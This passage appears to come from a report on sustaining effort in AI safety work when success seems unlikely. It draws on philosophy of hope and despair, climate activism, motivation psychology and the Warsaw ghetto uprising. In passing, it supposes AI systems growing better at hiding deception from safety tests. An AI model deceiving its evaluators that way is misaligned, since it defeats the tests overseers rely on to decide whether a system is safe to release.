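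Homeowners risk less with their precaution because they have money left over if they are wrong. An alignment researcher who wrongly acts as if a test works may help to release a dangerous system. She should therefore be hopeful that her effort is worthwhile but cautious about whether a system is safe.

Pettit also concedes that hopeful people may refuse to let someone take them through the discouraging evidence, because their hope might not survive it. He argues that they aren't lying to themselves, since they know exactly what they are doing. But his own list of kinds of self-deception includes deciding not to look for evidence that might upset a belief, so it is hard to see why this refusal doesn't count. Either way, the refusal should worry researchers, who may become badly misinformed about AI if they do the same. A researcher could reasonably ignore forecasts for a few weeks while she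 finishes a project, provided she sets a date for looking at them again and still reads any news that bears on whether the project could do harm.

Martin's account avoids much of this trouble. She objects that hopeful people typically think their actual chances are good enough to try, rather than acting as if those chances were better. On this view, the researcher can use the 5 percent estimate in all her reasoning, including when she chooses between plans, and still commit fully to the work.

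Neither account gives her a way to become hopeful at will. *Hope and Agency* adds a third cancer patient, Chris, who hears the same odds as Alan and Bess and despairs. The paper objects that Pettit and Martin both make hope too much a matter of decision. Chris can't choose to want a cure less or to believe in better odds, and he may still despair after hearing good reasons to hope.

### What despair might be good for

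*The Value of Climate Despair* (Menges and Altehenger, 2025) describes despair as an intense emotion that combines the thought that a terrible loss has happened or very probably will, pain at that thought, and a change in motivation that tends to make people withdraw. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 95 percent has the thought, but may not feel the pain or withdraw.

Menges and Altehenger think despair has some value, though they don't recommend it. They argue that someone who grieves a friend's death understands how bad it is better than someone who coldly judges it to be bad, and that the same is true of climate disasters. Despair also shows other people what someone cares about. More tentatively, they suggest that it gives people a break to rethink their goals. They base this on studies of sadness, which seems to make people deliberate longer and rely less on stereotypes,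 and they admit that the step from sadness to despair is "armchair thinking".

Some evidence counts against the usual objection that despairing people stop trying. Menges and Altehenger cite the sociologist Deborah Gould, who found that American AIDS activists turned to direct action in the 1980s after widespread despair over the deaths of friends and lovers. She thinks the despair pushed them to try riskier and more inventive tactics. Menges and Altehenger also cite three studies by Lucy Bird and colleagues in which supporters of racial equality and climate justice who felt more political despair took part in more legal protest. That could be because people who care a great deal both despair more and protest more.

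Philosophers also disagree about when despair fits the facts. According to Nguyen's *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*, Catriona McKinnon holds that despair fits only when nothing a person does is likely to make a difference. Nguyen thinks it does fit the climate crisis, because the structure of the crisis leaves people with so little power over it. He adds that telling young activists to cheer up can be an injustice, since it asks them to give up an accurate response because it is inconvenient. Jakob Huber defends passing despair, which can cure people of wishful thinking or fixation on one goal, but he does not defend the settled feeling that no action matters.

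McKinnon's test is useful for AI safety because it concerns the difference a person can make, not the overall odds. Someone who can raise the chance of survival from 5 to 5.01 percent has good reason to dread the outcome, but not to think the work is pointless. A person who has looked hard for useful work and found none has a better case for despair, though perhaps only about their own part.

### Hope as something people do

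People can't hope at will, but they can decide to go to a meeting or draft a letter. Several writers describe hope mainly as this kind of activity, or as a commitment that leads to it.

Václav Havel, the Czech dissident playwright and later president, distinguished hope from optimism in the 1980s. He called hope "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out", a phrase Mares (2025) uses in *Imagine Sisyphus happy* to introduce van der Lugt's book. Someone could keep this kind of hope even with no chance of success, but only for work that makes sense in itself. Telling the public the truth about a danger probably qualifies, but developing a method for aligning superintelligence that nobody will ever use is harder to defend this way.

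In *Hope in the Dark* (2004) and later essays, the American writer Rebecca Solnit bases hope on uncertainty, arguing that there is room to act because nobody knows what will happen. She says that optimists think things will be fine without them and pessimists think nothing can help, so both have an excuse to do nothing. Speyer makes a related point about AI, that there is "still a lot of blank map", and that people's forecasts may be less bleak than their best models suggest once they allow for what they don't know. But surprises can also be bad, and a researcher who estimates a 5 percent chance of success should already have included the good ones. Solnit's argument works best against people who treat a 5 percent chance as no chance.

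Joanna Macy, a scholar of Buddhism and environmental activist, treated hope as something to practise. In *Active Hope* (2012), she and Chris Johnstone describe three steps: see reality clearly, identify the direction one would like things to move in, and take a step in that direction. None of these requires optimism. A researcher might write down her honest forecast, decide that she wants companies to stop a release when a test finds deception, and spend the week drafting a rule that would require it. Starting with the facts gives her some protection against wishful thinking. The method doesn't include a way to choose the most helpful action, so she still has to compare drafting the rule with other things she could do that week.

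Mariame Kaba, an American organizer who campaigns to abolish prisons, says that "hope is a discipline", an idea she took from a nun. She means that hope is something people practice every day, whatever they feel. She also sees herself as a small part of a struggle that began before her and will continue after her. *Perpetual Struggle* similarly argues that people who accept that great evils will never end can stay motivated, and even cheerful, if they find better things to hope for than a final victory. AI safety workers can adopt the daily practice, but they can't rely on the struggle continuing after them, since extinction would leave nobody to continue it.

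Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) describes the hardest case, that of Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people of Montana. The Crow had understood a good life in terms of hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. When the buffalo disappeared and the Crow moved onto a reservation, nothing anyone did could count as success in those terms. Plenty Coups told his biographer that after this "nothing happened". As a boy he had dreamed that the buffalo would vanish and a storm would flatten a forest, leaving only the tree where a chickadee lived. The chickadee learns by listening to others, and the elders took the dream as advice to learn from white people. Plenty Coups followed that advice for the rest of his life, trusting that something good would emerge although he couldn't picture what.

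Stonestreet reports Martin's view that this kind of hope can't be disappointed, because someone who can't imagine the outcome can't get evidence against it. That makes the hope durable, but useless for choosing between plans. It may still help someone whose whole approach to alignment has failed and who has to carry on for a while without a new one. The Crow's situation isn't comparable to extinction, because they lost a way of life but survived to build another. Lear's book is more useful to people who expect to survive the arrival of superintelligence but lose the work and responsibilities that gave their lives a point.

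### The climate movement's argument about hope

Climate activists were arguing about hope well before the dignity post. Paul Kingsnorth, a British environmentalist, gave up campaigning and helped start the Dark Mountain project, in which writers and artists try to come to terms with ruin. The Nation's *Fighting Despair to Fight Climate Change* quotes him saying that he could no longer tell his comrades "We only need one more push", because he didn't believe it.

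Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability, went further in his 2018 paper "Deep Adaptation". He told readers to expect their societies to collapse in the near term, and to ask what they most wanted to keep, what they should let go of and what they could bring back. Critics within the movement replied that climate science didn't show collapse to be inevitable. The novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* in 2019 that people should stop pretending they could prevent catastrophe. He still wanted them to cut emissions, but also to put some of their hope in smaller projects that could succeed, such as a community farm.

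*Existential therapy for the end of civilisation* (Szumer, 2021) discusses Roy Scranton, an American writer who served in Iraq. Scranton wrote that people must understand "that this civilization is already dead" before they can adapt. He learned this attitude while driving a Humvee around Baghdad. Each morning he imagined being blown up or shot. He then told himself not to worry, because he was already dead and all that mattered was doing his best to bring everyone else back alive.

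Scranton was acting as if the worst had happened, much as Pettit's hopeful person acts as if the best will. He knew he might survive, and he did. The pretense took away his fear and let him concentrate on the other soldiers. A gloomy assumption, like a hopeful one, can therefore steady a person. But people should be equally careful not to base their plans on either, because a soldier who really believed he was dead would have no reason to check the road for bombs.

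Michael Mann, a leading climate scientist, thinks such writing does serious damage. Szumer reports his argument that people who want to delay action have encouraged "doomism", and that it "may be more harmful now than climate-change denial itself". In an Australian poll, the share of people who thought it was too late to deal with global warming rose from 15 percent in 2006 to 28 percent in 2019. La Vie des idées (2022), reviewing a book by the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, also warns that despair could help bring about the outcome people fear. Experiments can test whether gloomy messages discourage people.

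Others in the movement reject both despair and cheerfulness. Greta Thunberg told an audience at Davos, "I don't want your hope", and New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* notes that van der Lugt counts her as a hopeful pessimist. The climate scientist Kate Marvel wrote in 2018 that people need courage more than hope, and defined courage as "the resolve to do well without the assurance of a happy ending". The brave person in Aristotle's storm at sea shows similar courage after giving up hope of rescue, but Marvel's readers can still do something about the danger.

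Szumer found comfort in Scranton's books but rejects his conclusion. A person's death is final and certain, while "doomed" could describe anything from extinction to a grim but functioning city. There is also a "massive difference between 1.5 and 4 degrees of warming", and political choices will largely determine which occurs. This is the best answer to climate doomism, because there is always another fraction of a degree of warming to prevent. The argument doesn't apply directly to AI, as Yudkowsky's contrast between the two problems shows. The nearest equivalent is a small rise in the probability of survival, which is worth as much but is far harder to see or celebrate.

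Mann's suspicion about who benefits applies more easily to AI. A company that wants to avoid regulation gains if the public believes that nobody can stop AI, just as an oil company gains if people think it is too late to cut emissions. People who expect a catastrophe should therefore distinguish "this will probably happen" from "nobody can prevent it". In *Individual Responsibility and the Ethics of Hoping*, Dout and Obst defend a duty to act in hope for a fairer climate future, and they hold that this duty differs for more and less advantaged people. By the same reasoning, a senior researcher at an AI company has less excuse for giving up than a student with no influence.

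### Solstices and campaigns

People worried about AI have developed some shared practices. One is the Secular Solstice, a midwinter evening of songs and speeches. Raymond Arnold, who ran the puzzle-game exercise, started it in New York in 2011, and groups in several cities now hold one every December. The lights gradually dim until the audience sits in darkness, and then the lights come back on.

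*Dying Outside, Part 2*, by Finney, More and Alexander, is a 2022 speech for the moment before someone blows out the last candle. It is about Hal Finney, a programmer who developed ALS, a fatal disease that gradually paralyzes the body. By 2013 he could move little except his eyes, but he was still writing code with an eye tracker, about 50 times slower than before. When he died in 2014, a company froze his body in case future medicine could revive him. Prediction markets put the chance of revival at 6 percent.

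The speaker calls despair an error of reasoning and a moral vice, and says that people who get terrible news should change their beliefs by exactly the right amount, which rules out both denial and "a pit of infinite depression". This is a good argument against exaggerating the danger, but it is weaker against Menges and Altehenger, who would say that someone can have the probability exactly right and be in great pain because of it.

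The speaker also hates the "death with dignity" framing and thinks humanity's chances are fairly good, but he uses the darkest night of the year to consider that they might not be. The next morning, he says, he will go back to agreeing with the optimists. His focus changes overnight while his estimate stays the same. The ritual lets people feel a version of Huber's passing despair in company and for a fixed time. That seems safer than facing the same thoughts alone, though someone who is already struggling might find even a minute of it too much.

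Campaigners for a pause practise hope more publicly. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. One of the London strikers wanted DeepMind's head to say that the company would stop releasing more powerful models if its competitors did the same. Success for this cause mostly means that nothing terrible has happened yet, and MIRI's book giveaway in September 2026 was openly a celebration of still being alive.

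Unlike a lone researcher's work, each person's effort in a campaign is wasted unless many others join in. Pettit thinks groups solve this problem with a kind of ceremony in which everyone openly agrees to act as if the others will do their part. Such groups fall apart when members go back to their private doubts. The campaign around MIRI's book tried a method that requires less faith, asking people to pledge to march in Washington only if 100,000 others pledged too. Someone who thinks the march will probably never happen can sign honestly, and each signature makes it a little more likely.

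## Keeping up effort when expected success is low: what psychology has found

Pettit worried that a 10 percent chance of success could depress people so much that they would try less. Psychologists have tested ideas like this since the 1950s, mostly on students, children and members of the public doing short tasks. Many start from expectancy-value theory, which holds that motivation depends on how likely people think an action is to succeed (expectancy) multiplied by how much success would be worth to them (value). A very valuable goal can therefore motivate people even when success is unlikely, but no goal can if they think they have no chance.

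A person can have a different expectancy for each possible result of the same piece of work. Suppose the researcher who builds tests for deception thinks she has a 60 percent chance of finishing a good test this year, a 20 percent chance of getting her company to use it, and a tiny chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. Her motivation may depend on which of these results she has in mind while she works.

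### The pull of even odds

Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, calculated the strength of motivation by multiplying motive, expectancy and incentive. The motive is a lasting trait, such as how much a person enjoys achieving things. The expectancy is P, the person's estimate of the chance of success. Atkinson assumed that people take more pride in less likely successes, so he set the incentive at 1 − P. Personality Project's *Achievement Motivation and Test Anxiety* treats motive and incentive together as the "value" in expectancy-value theory.

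For any one person, the pull of a task is then proportional to P(1 − P). The pull is strongest when the chance of success is 50 percent, because succeeding at an easy task brings little pride, and success at a very hard one is unlikely. At 2 percent, the pull is about a thirteenth as strong.

| Chance of success | Pull, as a share of the pull at 50% (Atkinson) | The same, if success is worth the same at any odds |
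|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 33% | 88% | 66% |
| 10% | 36% | 20% |
| 5% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The last column drops the assumption about pride, since humanity's survival is not worth less if it turns out to be easy. Motivation is then only about half as strong when success is unlikely. But the researcher may care so much about survival that even 4 percent of the pull is stronger than any she would feel toward an ordinary job. Atkinson meant his formula for situations where people act only for the sake of achievement, and he knew that everyday life rarely comes close to that.

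P(1 − P) is also the slope of the logistic curve that Yudkowsky used to picture humanity's chances. If Atkinson was right, people feel most motivated at the odds where a small gain in log-odds adds most to the probability of success. This fits Yudkowsky's memory of fighting hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 percent. But that is only one person's memory, and he was also younger and less tired then.

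Atkinson tested the prediction by offering female college students a small cash prize for doing well at two 20-minute tasks. He told them how many competitors and prizes there were, which put their chance of winning at 1 in 20, 1 in 3, 1 in 2 or 3 in 4. They performed better at the middle odds than at the extremes. The students who cared most about achievement did best at about 1 in 3. Atkinson thought such people overestimate their chances, so that 1 in 3 feels to them like 1 in 2.

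He thought that people who mainly want to avoid failure are most anxious when the odds are even, so if they can choose, they pick a task they can hardly fail at or one so difficult that nobody would blame them for failing. The psychologist David McClelland saw something like this when five-year-olds played ring toss. Children with a strong desire to achieve were more likely to throw from a moderate distance, while the others were more likely to stand right next to the peg or so far away that they had almost no chance. Adults can also protect themselves from blame by choosing a hopeless cause. A researcher who keeps choosing projects that nobody expects to work, and avoids ones where she could visibly succeed or fail, might ask herself whether she is afraid of failing.

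The formula also predicts opposite reactions to bad news. If people who are keen to achieve start out 80 percent confident and then fail, they should become more motivated, because their estimate moves closer to one half. If they start below one half, their first failure should make them less motivated. The same grim forecast could therefore make an optimist work harder and a pessimist give up, which may partly explain why Yudkowsky's readers reacted so differently to the dignity post.

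### Why a hard goal can raise effort

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who studied goals at work for decades, found that people with specific, difficult goals generally performed better than people who had easy goals or were only trying to do their best. This seems to contradict Atkinson. In the meta-analyses they summarized, making a goal harder improved performance by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. Performance stopped rising when people reached the limits of their ability, and could fall when they were no longer committed to the goal.

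Many of these goals were targets on a scale, such as a number of problems to solve. Someone who aims for twenty and solves seventeen has still done more than someone who aimed for ten and stopped there. Atkinson's students were competing for a prize, so a near miss earned them nothing. Humanity's survival is more like the prize, but the researcher can still benefit from a hard goal if she picks one where falling short leaves something useful. If she wants her test to catch nine out of ten hidden deceptions and it catches eight, her colleagues can still use it.

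Jack Brehm, another American psychologist, was more interested in how hard people try than in how well they do. He assumed that people avoid wasting effort. According to *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, a 2025 review, he predicted that people try harder as a task gets more difficult, as long as success seems possible and worth the effort, and that their effort drops sharply once it doesn't. The goal's importance determines the most effort a person is willing to make. A more important goal therefore won't make people work harder at an easy task, but it will keep them trying at harder ones. *Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on effort during a working-memory task* cites an experiment by Richter and colleagues in which effort rose as the task got harder and fell once it became extremely difficult.

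These theories are easier to reconcile if choosing a task and working on it are treated as separate problems. Atkinson's formula is most useful for predicting which task people will choose. Brehm's theory explains how much effort they make once they have taken it on, and Locke and Latham show that people who have accepted a target do more when it is demanding. All of these theories would predict that effort collapses when people decide success is impossible.

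Part of the conflict remains, because Atkinson thought effort would peak at 50-50 odds even when people couldn't choose their task, and his students did perform worse when their chance of winning was 1 in 20. In Brehm's theory, a small cash prize justifies only a small effort, so students facing such long odds may have decided that it wasn't worth trying very hard. They might have tried harder for something they badly wanted.

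Brehm's theory links effort to the difficulty of a task, which can stay the same even when the chance of a good outcome falls. Suppose the researcher lowers her estimate of survival from 10 percent to 5 percent because rival companies have sped up. Her test is no harder to build, so the theory gives no reason to expect more effort from her. If she lowers her estimate because AI systems have become better at hiding deception, her test has become harder to build, and she may work harder, provided she still thinks she can succeed.

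Nobody knows how difficult alignment is, and that uncertainty may help people keep working on it. Brehm expected that when people can't tell how hard a task is, their effort depends directly on how much success matters to them. *High‐Definition tDCS of the DLPFC*, a 2026 study of effort and the heart's response to it, explains that such people can't match their effort to the task but can avoid putting in more than the goal is worth. *Clarity of task difficulty moderates the impact of the explicit achievement motive* (2021) applies the same idea to Atkinson's achievement motive, using tasks in which people squeeze a hand grip. A researcher who doesn't know whether alignment is feasible may therefore work as hard as its importance justifies, while one who is sure it is impossible has a reason to stop. This gives some support to Solnit's claim that uncertainty leaves room to act.

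### Small wins

Weick (1984), in *Small Wins*, argued that people tend to describe social problems as so enormous that they can no longer think clearly about them or act on them well. He attributed this to arousal, or how keyed up people are. Moderate arousal improves performance, but too much harms it, especially on difficult tasks. Highly aroused people fall back on the first things they learned, lose their most recent skills and miss signs that the situation has changed. Weick admitted that research on whether arousal narrows attention, one part of this account, had given mixed results.

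If he was right, calling a problem serious helps people who already know what to do but hinders people who still have to work it out. For example, alarm might help a volunteer phone senators with a prepared script but make it harder for a researcher to find a new approach to alignment.

Encouragement can also backfire. People who are told they can make a difference may stay fairly calm if they think this is nonsense. But those who think it might be true now face an important challenge they could either pass or fail, which Weick considered the most stressful kind. He thought they needed a task clearly within their abilities.

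Karl Weick defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". One of his examples was William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who put aside his mandate to clean up every part of the environment. Ruckelshaus found an obscure 80-year-old law on water pollution and announced lawsuits against five major cities on the agency's first day. These quick results helped the agency win more cases. A comparable win in AI safety might be persuading one company to publish the results of one deception test before it releases a system.

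Weick also thought small wins were harder to undo. He borrowed a fable about someone who has to count a thousand sheets of paper and loses count at every interruption. If they count the sheets in a single sequence, an interruption could force them to recount up to 999. Making stacks of ten and combining those into stacks of a hundred would leave them at most 27 stacks and single sheets to recount. Similarly, a modest rule about testing might survive a change of government that ends negotiations over a treaty.

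Small wins do not always add up to a large one. Weick wrote that they seldom follow a logical sequence and may have only a general direction in common. Such wins were enough for water pollution, because each lawsuit made some water cleaner. They may not be enough for superintelligence if Yudkowsky is right that humanity has to succeed on the first critical try. A hundred improvements to tests on weaker systems might not produce a test that works on that try.

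Weick cites a study of rayon factories in which minor technical changes accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in production costs. But ten to fifteen years after a major change, almost no minor improvements were left to make. Researchers who make steady small improvements to existing methods may likewise depend on someone else to find a new method.

Some small wins raise morale more than they advance the cause. The organizer Saul Alinsky once persuaded a demoralized neighborhood group to picket for the return of a medical service for infants, knowing that the authorities would agree if anyone asked. The group got what it demanded, and people who had almost given up became energetic again. That may have been worth an afternoon, but since a polite request would also have brought the service back, someone scoring the picket in log-odds should credit it only for what the group did next.

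Weick also thought small failures are easier to bear because people can see what went wrong and try again, whereas failing at something huge tends to make them lose faith in everything. He supported his argument mainly with examples of success, which show that small wins can build on each other but not how often they do.

### Near goals and distant ones

*Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation* (Bandura and Schunk, 1981) reports a controlled experiment on part of this question. The participants were 40 children, aged about eight on average, who were very bad at subtraction and had little interest in it. A third of them could not solve any of the 25 problems in the first test. Most of the children then worked alone through a 42-page course, in half-hour sessions on consecutive school days.

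The experimenters randomly assigned the children to four groups. They suggested that one group aim for at least six pages per session and that another aim to finish all 42 pages by the end of the seventh session, which is the same amount of work. They gave a third group no goal and told them only to do as many pages as possible. A control group took the tests without the course. The experimenters measured everyone's progress after four sessions.

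| Group | Share of the course completed | Average time per lesson | Accuracy in judging which problems they could solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near goal (six pages a session) | 74% | 21 minutes | 80% |
| Distant goal (42 pages in seven sessions) | 55% | 29 minutes | 54% |
| No goal | 53% | 30 minutes | 51% |
| Control | No course | No course | 60% |

The children with near goals also became better at subtraction than any other group. In a later session, when they could choose between subtraction and another task, 90 percent of the children with near goals did some subtraction, compared with about 40 percent of the rest. The distant goal had no clear advantage over having no goal. Each group had about ten children, so the difference in how much of the course they completed could be partly due to chance, but the differences in skill and later interest were clearer.

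The most useful result for AI safety may be that near goals made the children better judges of their own ability. Several of the framings proposed for doomed work could distort the beliefs of people who adopt them. Near goals might make people's beliefs more accurate, because a researcher who tries to finish a test by Friday finds out then whether her time estimate was right.

Bandura and Schunk point out that these children couldn't divide, so they had no way to turn 42 pages into a daily target. Adults often divide work this way without being told, and a researcher who already plans her weeks may gain less from the advice. The children also had a course designed to teach them subtraction. Nobody has written such a course for alignment, so a researcher can meet every weekly target and still be working on the wrong thing.

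Atkinson and Weick would disagree about how hard a researcher's targets should be. By Atkinson's formula, she should choose targets she expects to meet between a third and half of the time. Weick thought targets this uncertain cause the most stress and the worst thinking, so he would have wanted her to choose ones she felt almost sure of meeting. Atkinson agreed that even odds are the most frightening for people who dread failure, so an anxious researcher should probably start with easier targets than a bored one.

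### Joining a cause that will probably lose

People also join marches and strikes that they don't expect to succeed. Expectancy-value theory has trouble explaining this, because one extra marcher almost never decides the outcome. In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results from earlier research on collective action. People were more willing to take part if they identified with the group, felt it had suffered an injustice, or believed it could succeed. Each factor correlated moderately with taking part, at around 0.35, so belief in success mattered, but not noticeably more than the other two. Feelings such as anger predicted action better than an unemotional judgment that something was unfair.

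Later studies added moral conviction, the belief that something is simply wrong, as a motive. A person who opposes building superintelligence for that reason can march against it without estimating whether the march will work. But conviction doesn't help much in choosing between a march and a meeting with a regulator. People who are motivated by a group may also adopt its forecasts along with its goals.

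*How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier interviews with dozens of people at a climate march. When asked what gave them hope, many said they had none and were marching out of duty. Others had felt hopeless until they arrived and saw how many people had come, so taking part gave them hope. Mindwise's *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?*, from the University of Groningen, similarly recommends looking beyond hope and helping people solve problems through joint action.

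Weick defended something like the dutiful marchers' attitude. He wrote that people can justify what they do "not by belief in its efficacy but by an acceptance of its necessity", and gave Don Quixote as his example. But Don Quixote attacked windmills because he mistook them for giants, so a sense of duty is safest in people who also check whether they are working on the right problem.

Hopelessness can also change what people are willing to do. In 2011 Nicole Tausch and colleagues studied German students who opposed tuition fees, Muslims in India, and British Muslims angry about their country's foreign policy. People who thought their group could succeed were more likely to support ordinary protest, while those who thought it couldn't were more likely to support actions outside the accepted rules, including violence. The researchers suggested that people who see no chance of success may feel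 they have nothing to lose. Anger was mostly associated with peaceful protest, and contempt for opponents with the more extreme actions.

These correlations don't prove that hopelessness makes people violent, but they support Platformer's guess that people who believe in votes and laws are less likely to attack AI companies. They also suggest that campaigners can express anger at a company's decisions fairly safely, but should be more careful about teaching supporters to despise its employees.

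### What gloomy and hopeful messages do

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether frightening messages motivate people or paralyze them. According to *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025), some scholars worry that fear makes the problem look insurmountable, while others worry that people will become complacent without it. People replying to the dignity post disagreed in the same way, but researchers have run experiments on climate messages.

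In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) used the news that carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one left readers feeling less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help, and it did not make them feel more capable of making a difference. In a separate study of 574 people, negative emotions were strongly related to motivation, while hope was much less strongly related to it.

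The optimistic readers read that the problem was shrinking, which is a reason to worry less, but not that it was still severe and that they could help. A researcher who learns that someone else has nearly solved alignment might reasonably relax, but learning that her own test caught a deceptive system could have the opposite effect. The experiment is therefore a reason to be cautious about news of general progress, but it is weaker evidence about hope based on what a person can do.

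Marlon and colleagues tried to separate useful kinds of hope and doubt from harmful ones. They asked 674 Americans who accepted that the world was warming what made them hopeful or doubtful that people could reduce it. The most common answer to the question about hope was that they had none, given by 17 percent of those who responded. The researchers then surveyed 1,310 people about specific beliefs. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) quotes some of the survey statements.

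| Belief | Example | Political engagement and support for climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | "humanity will rise to the occasion" | Higher |
| Constructive doubt | "most people are unwilling to take individual action" | Higher |
| False hope | Nature will take care of the problem | Lower |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans can't affect the climate | Lower |

People can therefore be pessimistic about what others will do and still be active themselves. In AI, constructive doubt might be the belief that "companies probably won't slow down unless someone makes them", while "nobody can stop this technology" would be fatalistic. Someone with either belief could estimate a 5 percent chance of survival. But because these were surveys rather than experiments, they can't show whether constructive doubt makes people more active. Political engagement may have taught people to doubt their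 neighbors, and encouraging the same doubts in someone else might not make them more active.

The largest experiment found that a gloomy message could raise one kind of action and lower another. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short exercises and messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including a control group that read a literary passage. One message described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style meant to arouse negative emotions. It raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, the largest effect in the study. None of the eleven raised belief in climate change by more than 2.3 percent or support for climate policy by more than 2.6 percent.

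Participants could also earn real trees through a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. Each completed page earned one tree, up to eight. The gloomy message reduced the number of trees they earned. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people who were skeptical or unsure about climate change.

People may have planted fewer trees because they felt it was futile, or because they were short of time. The messages and exercises that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for the time taken, five of the eleven increased planting, though the gloomy message was not among them. Half of all participants completed every page of the task, so it could not show whether anything would have made them do more.

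The contrast still matters for people who write about AI risk. They can easily see how often people share a post, which takes a few seconds, but slow work is much harder to see. A frightening essay that spreads widely may look like a success even if some readers become less willing to spend a dull afternoon checking test results.

Experts are not good at predicting these effects either. In a related study, Vlasceanu and colleagues asked academics and members of the public to guess how the messages would change Americans' responses. The academics were better at predicting changes in belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting. This is a reason to distrust confident claims, from either side of the 2022 dispute, about how a grim post affects other people's work.

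A more recent tournament of climate messages, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint, a method widely promoted by environmental agencies and charities, did not change their behavior. A number that describes someone's personal contribution does not necessarily motivate them, so counting log-odds may help one researcher but not her colleagues.

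Some of the disagreement about hope may come from treating different kinds of action as the same. *Hopium or empowering hope?*, a 2023 meta-analysis, suggests that hope may encourage some forms of climate engagement more than others. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether the motivation to pursue a goal is part of hope or a separate belief in one's own effectiveness. If it is separate, a researcher who has lost hope for humanity could still be confident that she can build a good test.

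### From half an hour to ten years

Unlike nearly everyone in these experiments, an alignment researcher has expert knowledge, chose the work herself and may do it for a decade. Atkinson's tasks lasted 20 minutes, Bandura and Schunk tested children after four half-hour sessions, and the exercises in the 63-country study were designed to take five minutes or less. The lowest chance of success Atkinson tested was 1 in 20, which matches a 5 percent chance of survival but is fifty times higher than Yudkowsky's example of 0.1 percent.

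These effects could weaken or strengthen over time. A frightening message may lose its effect after a week, or it may do more harm when someone reads similar ones every day for years. Near goals might keep a researcher going for a decade, or she might get tired of meeting them while her forecast stays the same. The climate participants were also members of the public, most of whom could forget about the subject when the survey ended, while people in AI safety work on it every day.

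In 2021, Bensinger surveyed people at AI organizations about how likely they thought a bad outcome was, but not about how those beliefs affected their work. A safety organization could learn more by asking its staff each month for their p(doom), how likely they think their current project is to succeed, and what they have finished. If output fell after people became gloomier about humanity but not after they became gloomier about their own projects, a more hopeful forecast might help them more than a better project would. If the reverse were true, managers could focus less on p(doom) and more on giving people work they thought they could do. These records would not prove cause, since a failed project or a bad month at home could affect both mood and output, but they would at least cover people who do safety work, over a long enough time.

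## Learning from people who fought on in apparently hopeless causes

Psychologists have mostly tested people who stood to lose only half an hour and a small prize, whereas historians have records of people who gave years, or their lives, to causes they expected to lose. Some of these people wrote down what they thought their chances were and why they acted anyway. Their stories are weaker evidence of cause and effect than experiments are, because we can't see what the same people would have done if they had been more hopeful. But they do show how low odds affected people's plans as well as their morale.

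### The Warsaw ghetto

Over about 60 days in the summer of 1942, the Germans deported more than 265,000 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto and gassed almost all of them at Treblinka, according to The Forward's *A Life of Resistance*. Young activists responded by forming the Jewish Fighting Organization (ŻOB in Polish). Echoes & Reflections' *Personal Testimonies* (2017) includes an account of the founding meeting, when the whole ghetto had one pistol.

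The Germans came to empty the Warsaw ghetto on April 19, 1943. *The Forgotten Resistance* (Lehnstaedt, 2025) estimates that at most 600 people fought them, counting both ŻOB and a separate right-wing group, ŻZW. The fighters had mainly pistols, grenades and homemade firebombs, but they forced the SS to retreat on the first day.

The fighters did not expect to win or to live. Yitzhak Zuckerman, one of ŻOB's leaders, said 25 years later that "no one doubted how it was likely to turn out". Zivia Lubetkin, another leader, testified that people embraced and kissed each other that week even though they were almost certain to die, and that fighting made dying easier. The commander, Mordechai Anielewicz, used to shout that there was no way out. But Marek Edelman, who led one of the fighting groups, came to think that Anielewicz secretly kept "some kind of a childlike hope" of victory.

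The Warsaw ghetto fighters said they fought for revenge, to choose how they died, and because they cared what other people would think. On the fifth day of the revolt, Anielewicz wrote to Zuckerman that most of the ghetto's Jews would die sooner or later, but that a radio report about the fighting had encouraged him because it showed that people outside remembered them (*The Last Letter From Ghetto Revolt Commander Mordecai Anielewicz, Warsaw*, 1943). Edelman later explained that they shot because the world had always considered shooting the highest form of heroism (quoted in Tchorek-Bentall, *The Banality of Heroism*, 2023).

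ŻOB could fight openly for only a few days, and Anielewicz died in a bunker on May 8. The uprising lasted until May 16 because tens of thousands of unarmed people refused to leave more than 600 hiding places, and the SS had to burn, flood or smoke them out. The Germans deported almost 50,000 people to labor camps and, above all, to Treblinka. Their commander reported 16 dead on his side, while the Polish underground estimated 86.

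Some fighters survived, though they had not prepared to. Zuckerman told German investigators after the war that ŻOB had arranged no refuge outside the ghetto because nobody expected to be alive, and that its members had considered even thinking of escape "a human weakness". They had no bunkers of their own inside the ghetto either. When about 70 fighters got out, many of them through the sewers, their friends had to improvise trucks and hiding places. Nobody knows how many more would have lived if ŻOB had prepared for a small chance of survival.

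AI safety workers who expect extinction can make the same mistake. If governments suddenly agreed to halt AI development, campaigners would need draft laws, inspectors and people whom both sides trusted. Someone who dismisses such preparation as naive could waste the field's best opportunity. This is why MIRI's draft international agreement is useful, even if nobody is likely to sign it soon.

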